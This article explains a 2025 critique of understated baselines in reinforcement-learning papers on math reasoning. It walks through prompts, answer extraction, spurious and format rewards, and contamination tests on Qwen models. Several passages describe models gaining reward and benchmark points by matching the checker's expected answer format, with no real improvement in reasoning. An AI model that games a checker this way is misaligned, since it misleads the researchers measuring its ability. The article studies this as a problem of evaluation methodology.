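# Understated baselines in reinforcement learning for math: the 2025 critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu

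## How a model's starting score can come out too low

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Researchers measure its effect by testing the model before and after training on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. The score before training is the baseline, and the reported gain is the score after training minus the baseline, so a baseline that is too low makes the gain look too large. In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, that several widely read RLVR papers had understated their baselines.

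In each round of RLVR, the model writes several solutions to one problem. A checker compares each solution's final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rewarded solutions more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scales each solution's effect on the weights by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

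The reward depends on the form of an answer as well as its content, because the checker has to find the answer before grading it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. A model can therefore earn more reward by getting better at mathematics or by learning to put answers where the checker can find them. The benchmark score usually comes from a similar program, so either improvement raises it too.

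### What a base model does with a question

Many RLVR experiments start from a base model, which has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. Given a question, a base model produces a likely continuation, which may be an answer, a second question, or a remark about the first.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) build a general objection on this in *Position*. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the error. A base model that has picked up this pattern may answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A scoring program that reads only the letter records a mistake in reasoning, even though the whole passage may be sound. A wrong output may therefore mean either that the model cannot solve the problem or that its output was not an attempt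 to solve it. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound.

Chan and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on 13 open base models, including Qwen2.5 models. Half of the 15,200 prompts had a valid form: "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". The other half replaced the second premise with "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models completed both kinds with whichever clause the prompt had not yet repeated, which gave valid conclusions for the first kind and fallacies for the second. The experiment included no instruction-tuned models, so it can't show that further training removes the pattern, and a two-line syllogism is much simpler than a competition problem that takes a page of working. The confound doesn't depend on the experiment, though. Chan and colleagues accept that a base model's benchmark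 score is a useful predictor of its score after further training, but they doubt that anyone can easily tell how much of the later improvement is better reasoning and how much is better instruction-following. A gain from RLVR on a base model raises the same doubt.

The usual remedy is few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question to make the model more likely to continue with a worked answer. Zero-shot prompting gives no examples. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the Alibaba models at the centre of the dispute and scored all the base models few-shot, using four examples for the MATH benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen team also says on the download page for the 7-billion-parameter base model that it is typically used for completion and few-shot inference. Chan and colleagues warn that examples introduce confounds of their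 own because the model may just copy their surface format, although copying the format is much of what the evaluator wants on a mathematics benchmark.

Qwen2.5-Math is also not a very pure base model. Yang and colleagues describe a pretraining corpus of over a trillion tokens that includes question-and-answer pairs written by an earlier, instruction-tuned Qwen model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models answered every time when given only the question. So the bigger risk with these models is probably that text an evaluator adds around the question will disrupt their existing tendency to answer, rather than that they will drift away from the question.

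### From a question to a score

MATH-500 is the most important benchmark here. OpenAI made it by picking 500 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. Each problem in MATH-500 is worth 0.2 percentage points of a model's score.

One problem in the MATH test set is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 10 is divided by 9. The sum is 55, which is six nines plus one, so the answer is 1. Evaluators commonly put the question inside a chat template, a fixed text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), a paper on another training method, prints the default template for Qwen2.5-Math. It starts with the system message, which holds the general instructions: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`." The user's turn comes next and contains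 the question about the remainder. Each of these two parts has an opening and a closing marker. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The command `\boxed{}` comes from LaTeX, the language used to typeset mathematics, where it draws a frame around a formula. In a benchmark, it marks the answer so that the scoring program can find it.

The model now produces its output one token at a time. At a sampling temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches the evaluator's token limit. In a successful run, the output works through the sum and ends with `\boxed{1}`. The answer extractor takes the 1 out of the box, the checker compares it with the answer key, and the model gets credit for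 the problem. The evaluator does this for 500 problems and divides the number of credits by 500.

The evaluation setting is everything in this chain except the model's weights: the prompt, the template, any worked examples, the temperature, the token limit and the extractor.

### Where the points go missing

If the model works out the remainder correctly but ends with "so the remainder is 1", without a box, a strict extractor finds no answer and the model scores zero. A more lenient extractor takes the last number in the text and gives credit. Checkers can also reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. They also cite a finding that extraction alone can change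 a MATH score by up to 10 points. In another study they cover, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. At that rate, a model that solves 300 problems gets credit for about 269.

An error like this inflates the gain only when the checker rejects more correct answers from the untrained model than from the trained one. That is plausible, because a solution whose answer the checker can't find gets no reward in training. If the checker rejects the same share of correct answers before and after training, both scores shrink in proportion, and so does the gain.

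A bad prompt can also lower the score by changing what the model writes. With the same weights but another template, the model may get the addition wrong or drift into some other sort of text, and then the output contains no right answer for any extractor to find. Liu and colleagues got MATH-500 scores from 0% to 69% with the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B by changing only the text around the question.

Sampling and token limits can spoil a solution that was going well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) allowed 3,072 tokens per answer, because Qwen2.5-Math can handle only 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer together. Longer solutions are cut off before their final line. They also noticed that the base models often repeated themselves at the end of an answer. This happened in about 40% of MATH-500 outputs for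 the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20% for the 7-billion one, compared with about 2% for a small instruction-tuned Llama model. The numerical format of the weights can also shift a score. The smaller Qwen model scored 36.0% as downloaded, in a 16-bit format, and solved 18 more problems, for a score of 39.6%, after the training software had saved it in a 32-bit format, with no training in between.

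Each of these faults needs its own test. To test the extractor, the evaluator rescores the same outputs with a better program or a human reader. Rescoring can't expose a bad prompt, because the right answers aren't in the outputs, so the evaluator has to generate new outputs under another prompt and hold everything else fixed. But the new prompt may also lead the model to put more of its answers in boxes, so a higher score could still come from easier extraction unless someone judges both sets of outputs without regard to format. To test the token limit, the evaluator counts how many outputs reached it and then raises it, which lets the model finish solutions that were cut off but doesn't help a model stuck in a loop. To test temperature, the evaluator samples repeatedly and averages the scores, because the score from a single run above temperature 0 depends partly on chance.

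Some lost points could be blamed on either the answer extractor or the model's failure to stop. A base model might box the right answer, keep generating, make up a new problem and box the answer to that. An extractor that takes the last box then picks the wrong answer. Fixing either problem would give the model credit for its correct answer.

Wang and colleagues ran the first kind of test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Only about 60% of its MATH-500 outputs contained a box, so the extractor might have been missing many correct answers. To check, they had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each output contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. The extractor marked 180 problems correct (36.0%) and the judge 179 (35.8%). They disagreed on 21 problems (4.2%), so the judge must have accepted 10 answers that the extractor marked wrong and rejected 11 that it marked correct.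 If the judge was right each time, the extractor missed 10 correct answers, or 2 percentage points.

Language-model judges also make many mistakes; one that Gupta and Joshi report on wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect MATH-500 answers. Still, the result makes it unlikely that many correct solutions were marked wrong in this case because they lacked a box. The low score could still be due to the prompt, the repetition or the model's ability, and rescoring can't separate these explanations. The finding also doesn't extend to papers that used a stricter extractor.

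### Three ways to subtract

`acc(base, s)` is the accuracy of the base model under evaluation setting `s`, and `acc(RL, s)` is the accuracy of the same model after reinforcement learning. `s*` is a setting under which the base model scores higher than under `s`. In an invented example with a 500-problem benchmark, the base model solves 250 problems under `s` and 320 under `s*`, and the trained model solves 375 under `s`.

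| Comparison | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | `acc(RL, s) - acc(base, s)` | 75% − 50% = 25 points |
| Mixed comparison | `acc(RL, s) - acc(base, s*)` | 75% − 64% = 11 points |
| Matched comparison | `acc(RL, s*) - acc(base, s*)` | unknown − 64% |

The reported gain of 25 points correctly describes what happened under `s`, but 14 of those points were available without training, by moving the base model to `s*`. The remaining 11 points are not necessarily the gain from training, because they are the difference between the trained model's score under `s` and the base model's score under `s*`. The models therefore differ in setting as well as weights, and only the base model has the better setting. The difference equals the true gain under `s*` only if the trained model would score the same in both settings.

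Nobody in the example has tested the trained model under `s*`. If the better setting helps it as much as it helped the base model, by 70 problems, the trained model solves 445 and the gain is still 25 points. If the better setting makes no difference to the trained model, the gain is 11 points. Training may also have fitted the model so closely to `s` that changing the setting hurts it. If it solves 65 fewer problems as a result, its total is 310, which is lower than the untrained model's, and the gain is −2 points.

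The cause of the low baseline gives some hint of which outcome to expect. If the base model lost points mostly by leaving out the box, and training fixed that, then switching to `s*` should add little to the trained model's score, and 11 points is a reasonable guess for the gain. If `s` has a token limit that cuts off both models equally often, the gain may be closer to 25. Measuring it requires running the trained weights under `s*`.

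## Comparing published scores: the essay on seven papers

Chandak and colleagues compared the baselines printed in seven RLVR papers with scores published elsewhere for the same starting models, and ran no models themselves. Some of the scores came from Qwen's own releases, and others from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which put many models through one standardised evaluation. Prabhu was one of the two supervisors of that work, so some of the essay's reference scores come from one of its own authors. Where a paper described its evaluation settings, Chandak and colleagues tried, in their words, "to guess what might have gone wrong".

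Chandak, Goel and Prabhu chose papers that had drawn attention on X, with between 50,000 and more than 500,000 views each. Their sample therefore can't be used to estimate how common low baselines are across RLVR research.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu concluded that for most of the seven papers it is unclear how much the training helped, because the baselines are well below the official or standardised scores. In "quite a few cases", the trained model scores lower than the untrained model does in a proper evaluation. They argued that anyone could get the same improvement without changing the weights, by asking for the right answer format, parsing answers better, using the recommended temperature, allowing enough tokens or adding a few worked examples. In a copy of the essay on an online forum, the baselines are described more bluntly as "massively underreported" and the improvements as a possible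 mirage, though the copy also says that the methods may have promise.

Qwen's figures are few-shot, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu admit that comparing them with a trained model's zero-shot score is not fully fair. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting examples in the prompt, which requires no training. That is a reasonable demand of a method meant for use, but the comparison changes both the training and the prompt, so it doesn't measure what training changed. The standardised evaluation is zero-shot, so comparisons with it avoid this particular problem.

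The essay's summary ends by requesting that future papers be released with the trained weights and the model's individual outputs on the benchmark. Other researchers could then use the weights to make the matched comparison and the outputs to rescore the answers.

### Random rewards and a baseline of 49.4

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in *Spurious Rewards*, the first paper on the list. They replaced the usual reward with increasingly bad ones, and every one raised the model's MATH-500 score. For the majority-vote reward, they had the untrained model answer each training problem 64 times and treated its most common answer as correct. The format reward went to any solution with something inside `\boxed{}`, right or wrong. Another reward went only to solutions that matched a label known to be incorrect, and the random reward was a coin flip.

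The table uses the June 2025 version, which gives results after 300 training steps. The last column replaces the paper's baseline of 49.4% with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same model, so it too compares scores from different evaluations.

| Training reward | Score after training | Reported gain (from 49.4) | Mixed comparison (from 64.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |
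| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect labels | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The new baseline lowers every gain by 14.9 points, so the differences between gains stay the same. Rewarding correct answers beats random rewards by 7.7 points in both columns. With the paper's baseline, random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, which is why Shao and colleagues could describe the spurious gains as nearly matching the real one. That share falls to less than half with the higher baseline.

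Only the format reward ends up below the higher baseline, and this matters little because the deficit of 1.1 points is five or six problems out of 500. The result also depends on when training stops. Shao and colleagues report 71.4% for the format reward at step 150, which would be 7.1 points above the higher baseline. Random rewards do worse at that step, scoring 65.0%, hardly better than the untrained model's 64.3%. The essay quoted an earlier version of the paper, with gains of 16.4 points for format and 28.8 for correct answers. If that version reported the same baseline as the later one, its format result would be 1.5 points above 64.3% instead of 1.1 below.

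The 49.4 came from an ordinary setting. Shao and colleagues used the official system prompt for Qwen2.5-Math and added nothing to the question. The standardised evaluation also used a simple zero-shot prompt, yet the two scores for the same model on the same questions differed by 15 points.

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team accepts that prompt sensitivity can give different papers different baselines and make their absolute scores harder to compare. The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still reports gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones. But its abstract now says that large gains from random rewards can appear on Qwen models without any genuine improvement in capability. This is close to the essay's argument, although the paper reaches it by studying which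 of the model's existing habits the training amplifies.

### One training example

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models on a single problem, copied to fill each training batch of 128. One of the problems that worked best asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model could already do nearly all of it. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, and the model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong. It's hard to believe that the model learned much mathematics from this problem, yet training on it greatly raised MATH-500 scores.

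For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reported gain was 28.2 points, from 51.0% to 79.2%. Against the 64.3% baseline, the gain is 14.9 points. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best-known result is a gain of 37.6 points, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues report 51.7% for that base model, which would reduce the gain to 21.9 points. The mixed comparison is especially rough for the smaller model because the 51.7% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

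In both cases the higher baseline removes much of the gain, but much of it remains. So the essay's most striking claim, that some trained models do worse than a properly evaluated untrained one, doesn't apply to these two results.

It is also hard to say what Wang and colleagues did wrong. They used Qwen's official evaluation program, with temperature 0 on MATH-500, and their rescoring test suggests that the smaller model lost few points for leaving its answers unboxed. They acknowledge that fixing the model's output format accounts for much of the improvement from some training problems, and for a similarly large share of that from a full training set. But they maintain that training on the sail problem improves the model beyond that.

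Their main claim, that training on one example can work as well as training on many, doesn't depend on the baseline. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.6% after training on 1,209 problems and 79.2% after training on one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% in both cases. The team evaluated all these trained models in the same way, so a different starting score can't change their order, though it can affect how surprising the tie is. If both kinds of training mostly teach the model to give a finished answer in the expected form, one problem may well be enough.

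### Confidence as a reward

Several of the other papers train without correct answers and reward the model for confidence instead. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The reward is higher when the average entropy over the whole solution is lower.

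The dispute was about GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. GSM8K's solutions put the final number after four hash signs, whereas the Qwen Math models normally box it. In the version of 29 May 2025, which required the hash signs, these models had a baseline of 0. Almost any training that got them to use the hash signs would have looked like a huge gain in arithmetic.

A later version of the paper includes thanks to Chandak, Goel and Prabhu for their insights on evaluation, and its baselines are very different. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct goes from 95.6% to 96.7%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model goes from 85.2% to 86.3%. The text still describes the Math models as starting at "zero or near zero", which no longer matches the table. Of the six models tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct makes a large gain on GSM8K, from 38.1% to 49.2%. The other five gain about a point or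 less.

The later version has bigger gains on other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rises from 83.4% to 88.2% on MATH-500, but a format reward alone takes it to 87.3%. The margin over the format reward is larger on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rises from 11.0% to 27.0%, compared with 15.6% for the format reward. On both benchmarks, the team trained the models on the test questions, without the answers. GSM8K is the only benchmark in the paper with separate training and test problems, so it is the best guide to whether the improvement carries over to new questions. The improvement on GSM8K is tiny for Qwen models.

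This paper also helps show that something particular to Qwen, beyond a low baseline, must help explain the results in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 36.8% on MATH-500, while Prabhudesai and colleagues reported 49.6% for the same model. That 12.8-point gap is nearly as large as the one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and suggests that Llama also had easy points to gain, yet spurious rewards generally failed to improve the Llama models.

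Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a related measure, self-certainty, which is higher the further the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. They prompt base models with a chat template, which is the doubtful part of their setup. The template lowers Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores most. Before training, the model produces repetitive nonsense and scores 0.2% on GSM8K and 9.0% on MATH-500. After training with self-certainty, it scores 71.1% and 53.0%. Zhao and colleagues openly attribute part of the improvement to the model learning to follow instructions.

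For Qwen2.5-3B, the gains are from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500. Ordinary RLVR with correct answers reaches 82.6% and 63.6% from the same starting point. As with the one-example result, changing the baseline does not affect the comparison between the two trained models.

Their results for larger models show the problem even without outside figures for comparison. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 55.3% on GSM8K, 12 points below the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Qwen3-14B, which is newer and larger, starts at 48.0% on GSM8K's grade-school problems but 79.4% on the much harder competition problems in MATH-500. A model with that MATH-500 score can surely do the arithmetic in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues report one likely cause. In early trials, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model would solve the problem and then start an unrelated one, so they simplified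 the system prompt for the larger models. After training, Qwen3-14B reaches 86.4% on GSM8K, but most of that 38-point gain probably has little to do with reasoning.

The MATH-500 baseline for Qwen2.5-7B, however, looks fine. Zhao and colleagues report 63.6%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues report 64.6%. Training raises the score to 75.0%, a gain of 11.4 points over the first baseline and 10.4 over the second. A paper can evidently have a bad baseline on one benchmark and a sound one on another, even for the same model.

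A standardised evaluation can also give a base model a lower score. Hochlehnert and colleagues give the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model 3.3% on MATH-500, compared with the 9.0% that Zhao and colleagues used, so the gain measured from the standardised figure would be even larger than Zhao and colleagues reported. Self-certainty brings smaller gains for models already trained to follow instructions, where the template should do less damage. Scores on MATH rise by 4 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 7 for an instruction-tuned OLMo model, compared with 44 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

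The remaining three papers also try to do without a conventional answer checker. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward low entropy, much as Prabhudesai and colleagues do. When Zhao and colleagues tried such a reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt. On the 3-billion-parameter model, performance was about as good as with self-certainty at first, then declined. These trials raise a doubt about the method's stability, separate from any doubt about its baseline.

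In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) reward a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. Other teams' results with this kind of reward suggest that the gain depends heavily on the starting score. Shao and colleagues gained 27.1 points from majority voting on a base model that started at 49.4%. Prabhudesai and colleagues gained 6 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 76.2%, even though they trained on the test questions. The models and training data differ, so the baseline may not fully explain the difference in gains.

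*Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* (2025) keeps the reference answers but drops the program that checks the model's answers against them. The model writes its reasoning, and training then raises the probability it gives to the reference answer. The essay criticizes the baselines in most of the seven papers, but not all, so it would be a mistake to discount the gains in these last three without comparing their baselines one by one.

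### The objection in the comments

On the forum copy of the essay, a commenter who had checked the figures for *Spurious Rewards* raised two problems. The first was that Qwen's own technical report lists a score of only 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with four worked examples in the prompt. The 49% baseline therefore seemed entirely believable to the commenter, who asked whether Qwen's evaluation was supposed to be wrong as well.

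The commenter's second, more general objection was that the authors needed to run their preferred evaluation on the trained weights as well as the base model to support their claim. Their figures were equally consistent with a better evaluation adding 15 points to scores both before and after training or only to those before. The commenter conceded that the large gap between Qwen's base and instruction-tuned models left plenty of room for spurious explanations.

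Chandak, Goel and Prabhu replied that the 55.4% score was for the full MATH test set, so it was not comparable with a MATH-500 score. They later pointed to two other papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which reported MATH-500 baselines close to theirs for the same model (64.8% and 63.6%). They agreed about the second problem and said that ideally someone would re-evaluate all the models in the same way, but as far as they knew the papers had released no weights. They said their main point was only to ask whether RL improves reasoning if a change of inference settings can also raise accuracy.

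The commenter then offered a milder reading of the essay. They had first understood it to claim that the papers were probably wrong, but now understood it to claim that the papers "provide insufficient evidence to be confident in their conclusions". The authors accepted this as a good takeaway.

Their answer about the 55.4% is weaker than it looks. The 500 problems were chosen uniformly at random, so a model that solves 55% of the full set should usually score within about 2 points of that on the 500, and a 9-point difference would be very unlikely. Most of the gap between 55.4% and 64.3% must therefore come from how the two teams evaluated the model. This supports the essay's view that evaluation settings matter a great deal, but it also means Qwen's own figure is closer to the disputed 49.4% than to the essay's replacement for it. Measured from 55.4%, the gains in *Spurious Rewards* would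 be 15.4 points with random rewards, 7.8 with format rewards and 23.1 with rewards for correct answers.

A better evaluation also seems unlikely to add the same 15 points to every model's score. If it did, the model trained on correct answers would score about 93% on MATH-500, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 82.9% in the standardised evaluation. The trained model probably had less to gain from a better setting than the base model did, but how much less can't be determined from published scores. Others can measure this for at least one of the papers, since Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that their model is open source.

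## Experiments that change the prompt, the reward or the test

Chandak and colleagues could compare only published scores, but some of the teams they criticised ran experiments that bear directly on the dispute, keeping the starting model fixed and changing the prompt or the reward. A group at Fudan University later changed the test as well. Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters (the 1.5B and 7B models).

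### Better prompts without training

Liu and colleagues tested the 7B model with four prompts and got scores from 0% to 69%. The template from DeepSeek-R1, which describes a conversation and asks for the reasoning and the answer between special tags, gave 0%. Qwen's own chat template gave 50.6%, four solved examples gave 61.6%, and the bare question gave 69.0%. The 1.5B model also did best with the bare question, scoring 61.8% compared with 33.0% under Qwen's template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data joined questions directly to their answers, which would explain why a template lowers the score.

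Their 50.6% is close to the scores that Shao and colleagues (49.4%) and Wang and colleagues (51.0%) had reported for this model, all under ordinary Qwen prompts. This agreement also helps explain the disputed baselines without assuming that anyone's evaluation code was faulty.

Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the 7B model. One of them, Latin placeholder text from a LaTeX package, raised the score by 19.4 points even though it has nothing to do with mathematics. In their follow-up post to Spurious Rewards, they asked whether this was a feature or a bug.

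| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Outputs with an answer the extractor could find | Correct among those outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| From *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| From the standardised evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Latin filler | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

With the prompt from the standardised evaluation, the score comes within three points of the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues reported, so the prompt accounts for most of the 15-point gap between the two baselines. Easier answer extraction can't be the main reason, because adding "Math Problem:" made answers harder to find and still raised the score by 6.4 points. The filler result may slightly overstate how much arbitrary text helps, because Shao and colleagues found that other arbitrary passages don't always help,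 and they measured this one on the same 500 problems.

They also made the models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the 7B model's score by 15.0 points, to 64.4%, and the 1.5B model's by 24.2 points, to 60.4%. Neither model could run code, so each wrote a program and then predicted its output. Without the line, the 7B model already did this in 65.0% of its answers, and it got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. The same line lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it does not help models in general.

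To find out whether a better prompt removes the gain from training, Shao and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 7B model with each of the five prompts and tested each copy with its own prompt. They published the results as curves, without a table of final scores, but they state that the default, "Math Problem:" and *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompts led to similar performance after training. Before training, the model scored 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% with these three prompts, respectively, so the gain with the *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompt should be about 14 points smaller than with the default.

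With correct answers as the reward, the model in the main experiment reached 78.2% at step 150 under the default prompt, a gain of 28.8 points. If the *SimpleRL-Zoo* copy ended near the same score, its gain was about 15 points, so a better prompt would remove about half the gain. With random rewards, the model had reached only 65.0% at that step, so almost none of the gain would be left, although that run was still improving and later reached 70.8%. These are rough estimates because scores described as "similar" could differ by several points. The experiment shows how much training would have helped someone who had started with a better prompt. It doesn't compare one set of trained weights under two prompts, since each prompt had its own training run.

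### Rewarding the form of an answer

Wang and colleagues tested whether one-shot RLVR does anything besides correct the output format. They trained the 1.5B model on the sail problem again, this time with a format reward. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded correctness. The format reward therefore produced 80% of the correctness reward's gain without any information about which answers were right. On the average of six mathematics benchmarks, it produced two thirds of the gain, raising the score from 17.6% to 29.2%, compared with 35.0% for the correctness reward.

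Other changes to the 1.5B model brought similar improvements.

| Change to the 1.5B model or its prompt | Training | MATH-500 score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Solved sail problem in the prompt | None | 59.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Python opening line | None | 60.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| No template | None | 61.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Pressure towards more varied tokens, no reward | 20 steps | 63.4% | Wang and colleagues |
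| Format reward, sail problem | RLVR | 65.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Correctness reward, cube root of 2,048 only | RLVR | 65.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Correctness reward, sail problem | RLVR | 72.8% | Wang and colleagues |

Six very different changes all raise accuracy to between 59% and 66%, and three of them involve no training. Almost any change that disturbed the model's usual behaviour under Qwen's template seems to have added about 25 points. Only training on the full sail problem with a correctness reward goes clearly further, beating the format reward by 7.4 points, or 37 problems. This lead appears to depend on the training problem, because rewarding correct answers to the last step alone, the cube root, did no better on MATH-500 than rewarding format.

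Correct answers that the grader missed don't explain the baseline of 36.0%, since the language-model judge gave almost the same score. Wang and colleagues repeated this check during training. By step 60, the share of outputs with a box had risen from about 60% to 97.4%, and the judge's score had risen to 70.6%, so the model was getting many more answers right as well as boxing more of them. From step 60 to step 1,860, the judge's score rose slightly further, to 74.6%, while the share with a box fell to 94.2%, so more boxing can't explain the later improvement.

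The 1.5B model's frequent repetition is a more likely cause of the low baseline, because a loop that starts before the answer can use up the whole token limit. Shao and colleagues tested how much repetition matters by giving a reward of 1 to any output that did not contain a string repeated more than ten times, whether or not the mathematics was correct. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, but it did little for other models or made them worse. The template may cause some of the repetition, which would fit the much better scores on questions given without it. Counting repetitive outputs with and without the template would test this.

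The gain from the format reward seems to depend on the model using more code. When Shao and colleagues gave this reward only to outputs that did not contain the word "python", it no longer improved the 7B model. Rewards for correct answers still worked under the same restriction. Incorrect labels still produced as large a gain on MATH-500, but a smaller one on harder benchmarks. These other rewards must therefore also work in some other way.

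Putting a worked example in the prompt takes less compute than any other alternative to one-shot training. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and the 7B model's own solution to it before each question. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on that problem. The example did slightly better than training on OlympiadBench and on Minerva Math, a set of 272 university science problems. With the standard few-shot prompt, which contains Qwen's four official examples, the model reached only 59.2% on MATH-500, so an evaluator using that prompt would have missed most of the improvement.

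The 1.5B model scored 59.0% with the sail example and 72.8% after training. Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds something that neither a format reward nor an example easily provides. The evidence for this is good on the 1.5B model. On the 7B model, training beat the example by only 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 points on the six-benchmark average, and only the untrained model was given the example.

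### New test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the spurious-reward training on the 7B model and compared the results with the untrained model's score on questions without the template. The untrained model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Training mostly brought scores to about the higher figure, and Wu and colleagues attribute the apparent gains largely to adaptation to the template. The final scores in *Spurious Rewards* fit this explanation well, since random rewards ended at 70.8% and incorrect labels at 73.5%, both close to 72.2%, while correct answers reached 78.5%. The instruction-tuned 7B model, which scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it, gained little from the same training.

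Wu and colleagues also suspected that the Qwen model had seen the test. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the question exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. It therefore answered more questions correctly from partial questions without a template than from complete questions with the template. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the questions and answered 2.4% correctly. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

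This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data, probably with solutions, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains from training. Given the first 60% of each Minerva Math question, the 7B model could complete only one of the 272, so there is little sign of contamination on that benchmark. Yet Wang and colleagues' format reward raised the 1.5B model, which has the same pretraining corpus, from 8.1% to 22.1% on it. Shao and colleagues also report that the 7B model keeps its accuracy on familiar problems with changed numbers, which a model that had only memorised the answers would get wrong.

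To remove contamination altogether, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. They made 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps, then trained the 7B model on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, separately for 5-step and 10-step problems. Many answers are long decimals, which the model would almost never match exactly, so an all-or-nothing reward would have taught it little. They used a graded reward instead, where `a` is the model's answer, `b` is the correct one and `ε` is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

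`reward = 1 - 0.5 * min(|a - b|, 1) - 0.5 * min(|a - b| / (|b| + ε), 1)`

The correct answer to one 5-step problem is 8586.00036544592. A response of 8586 earns about 0.9998, and 8596 earns about 0.5 because it loses all the credit for absolute error but hardly any for relative error.

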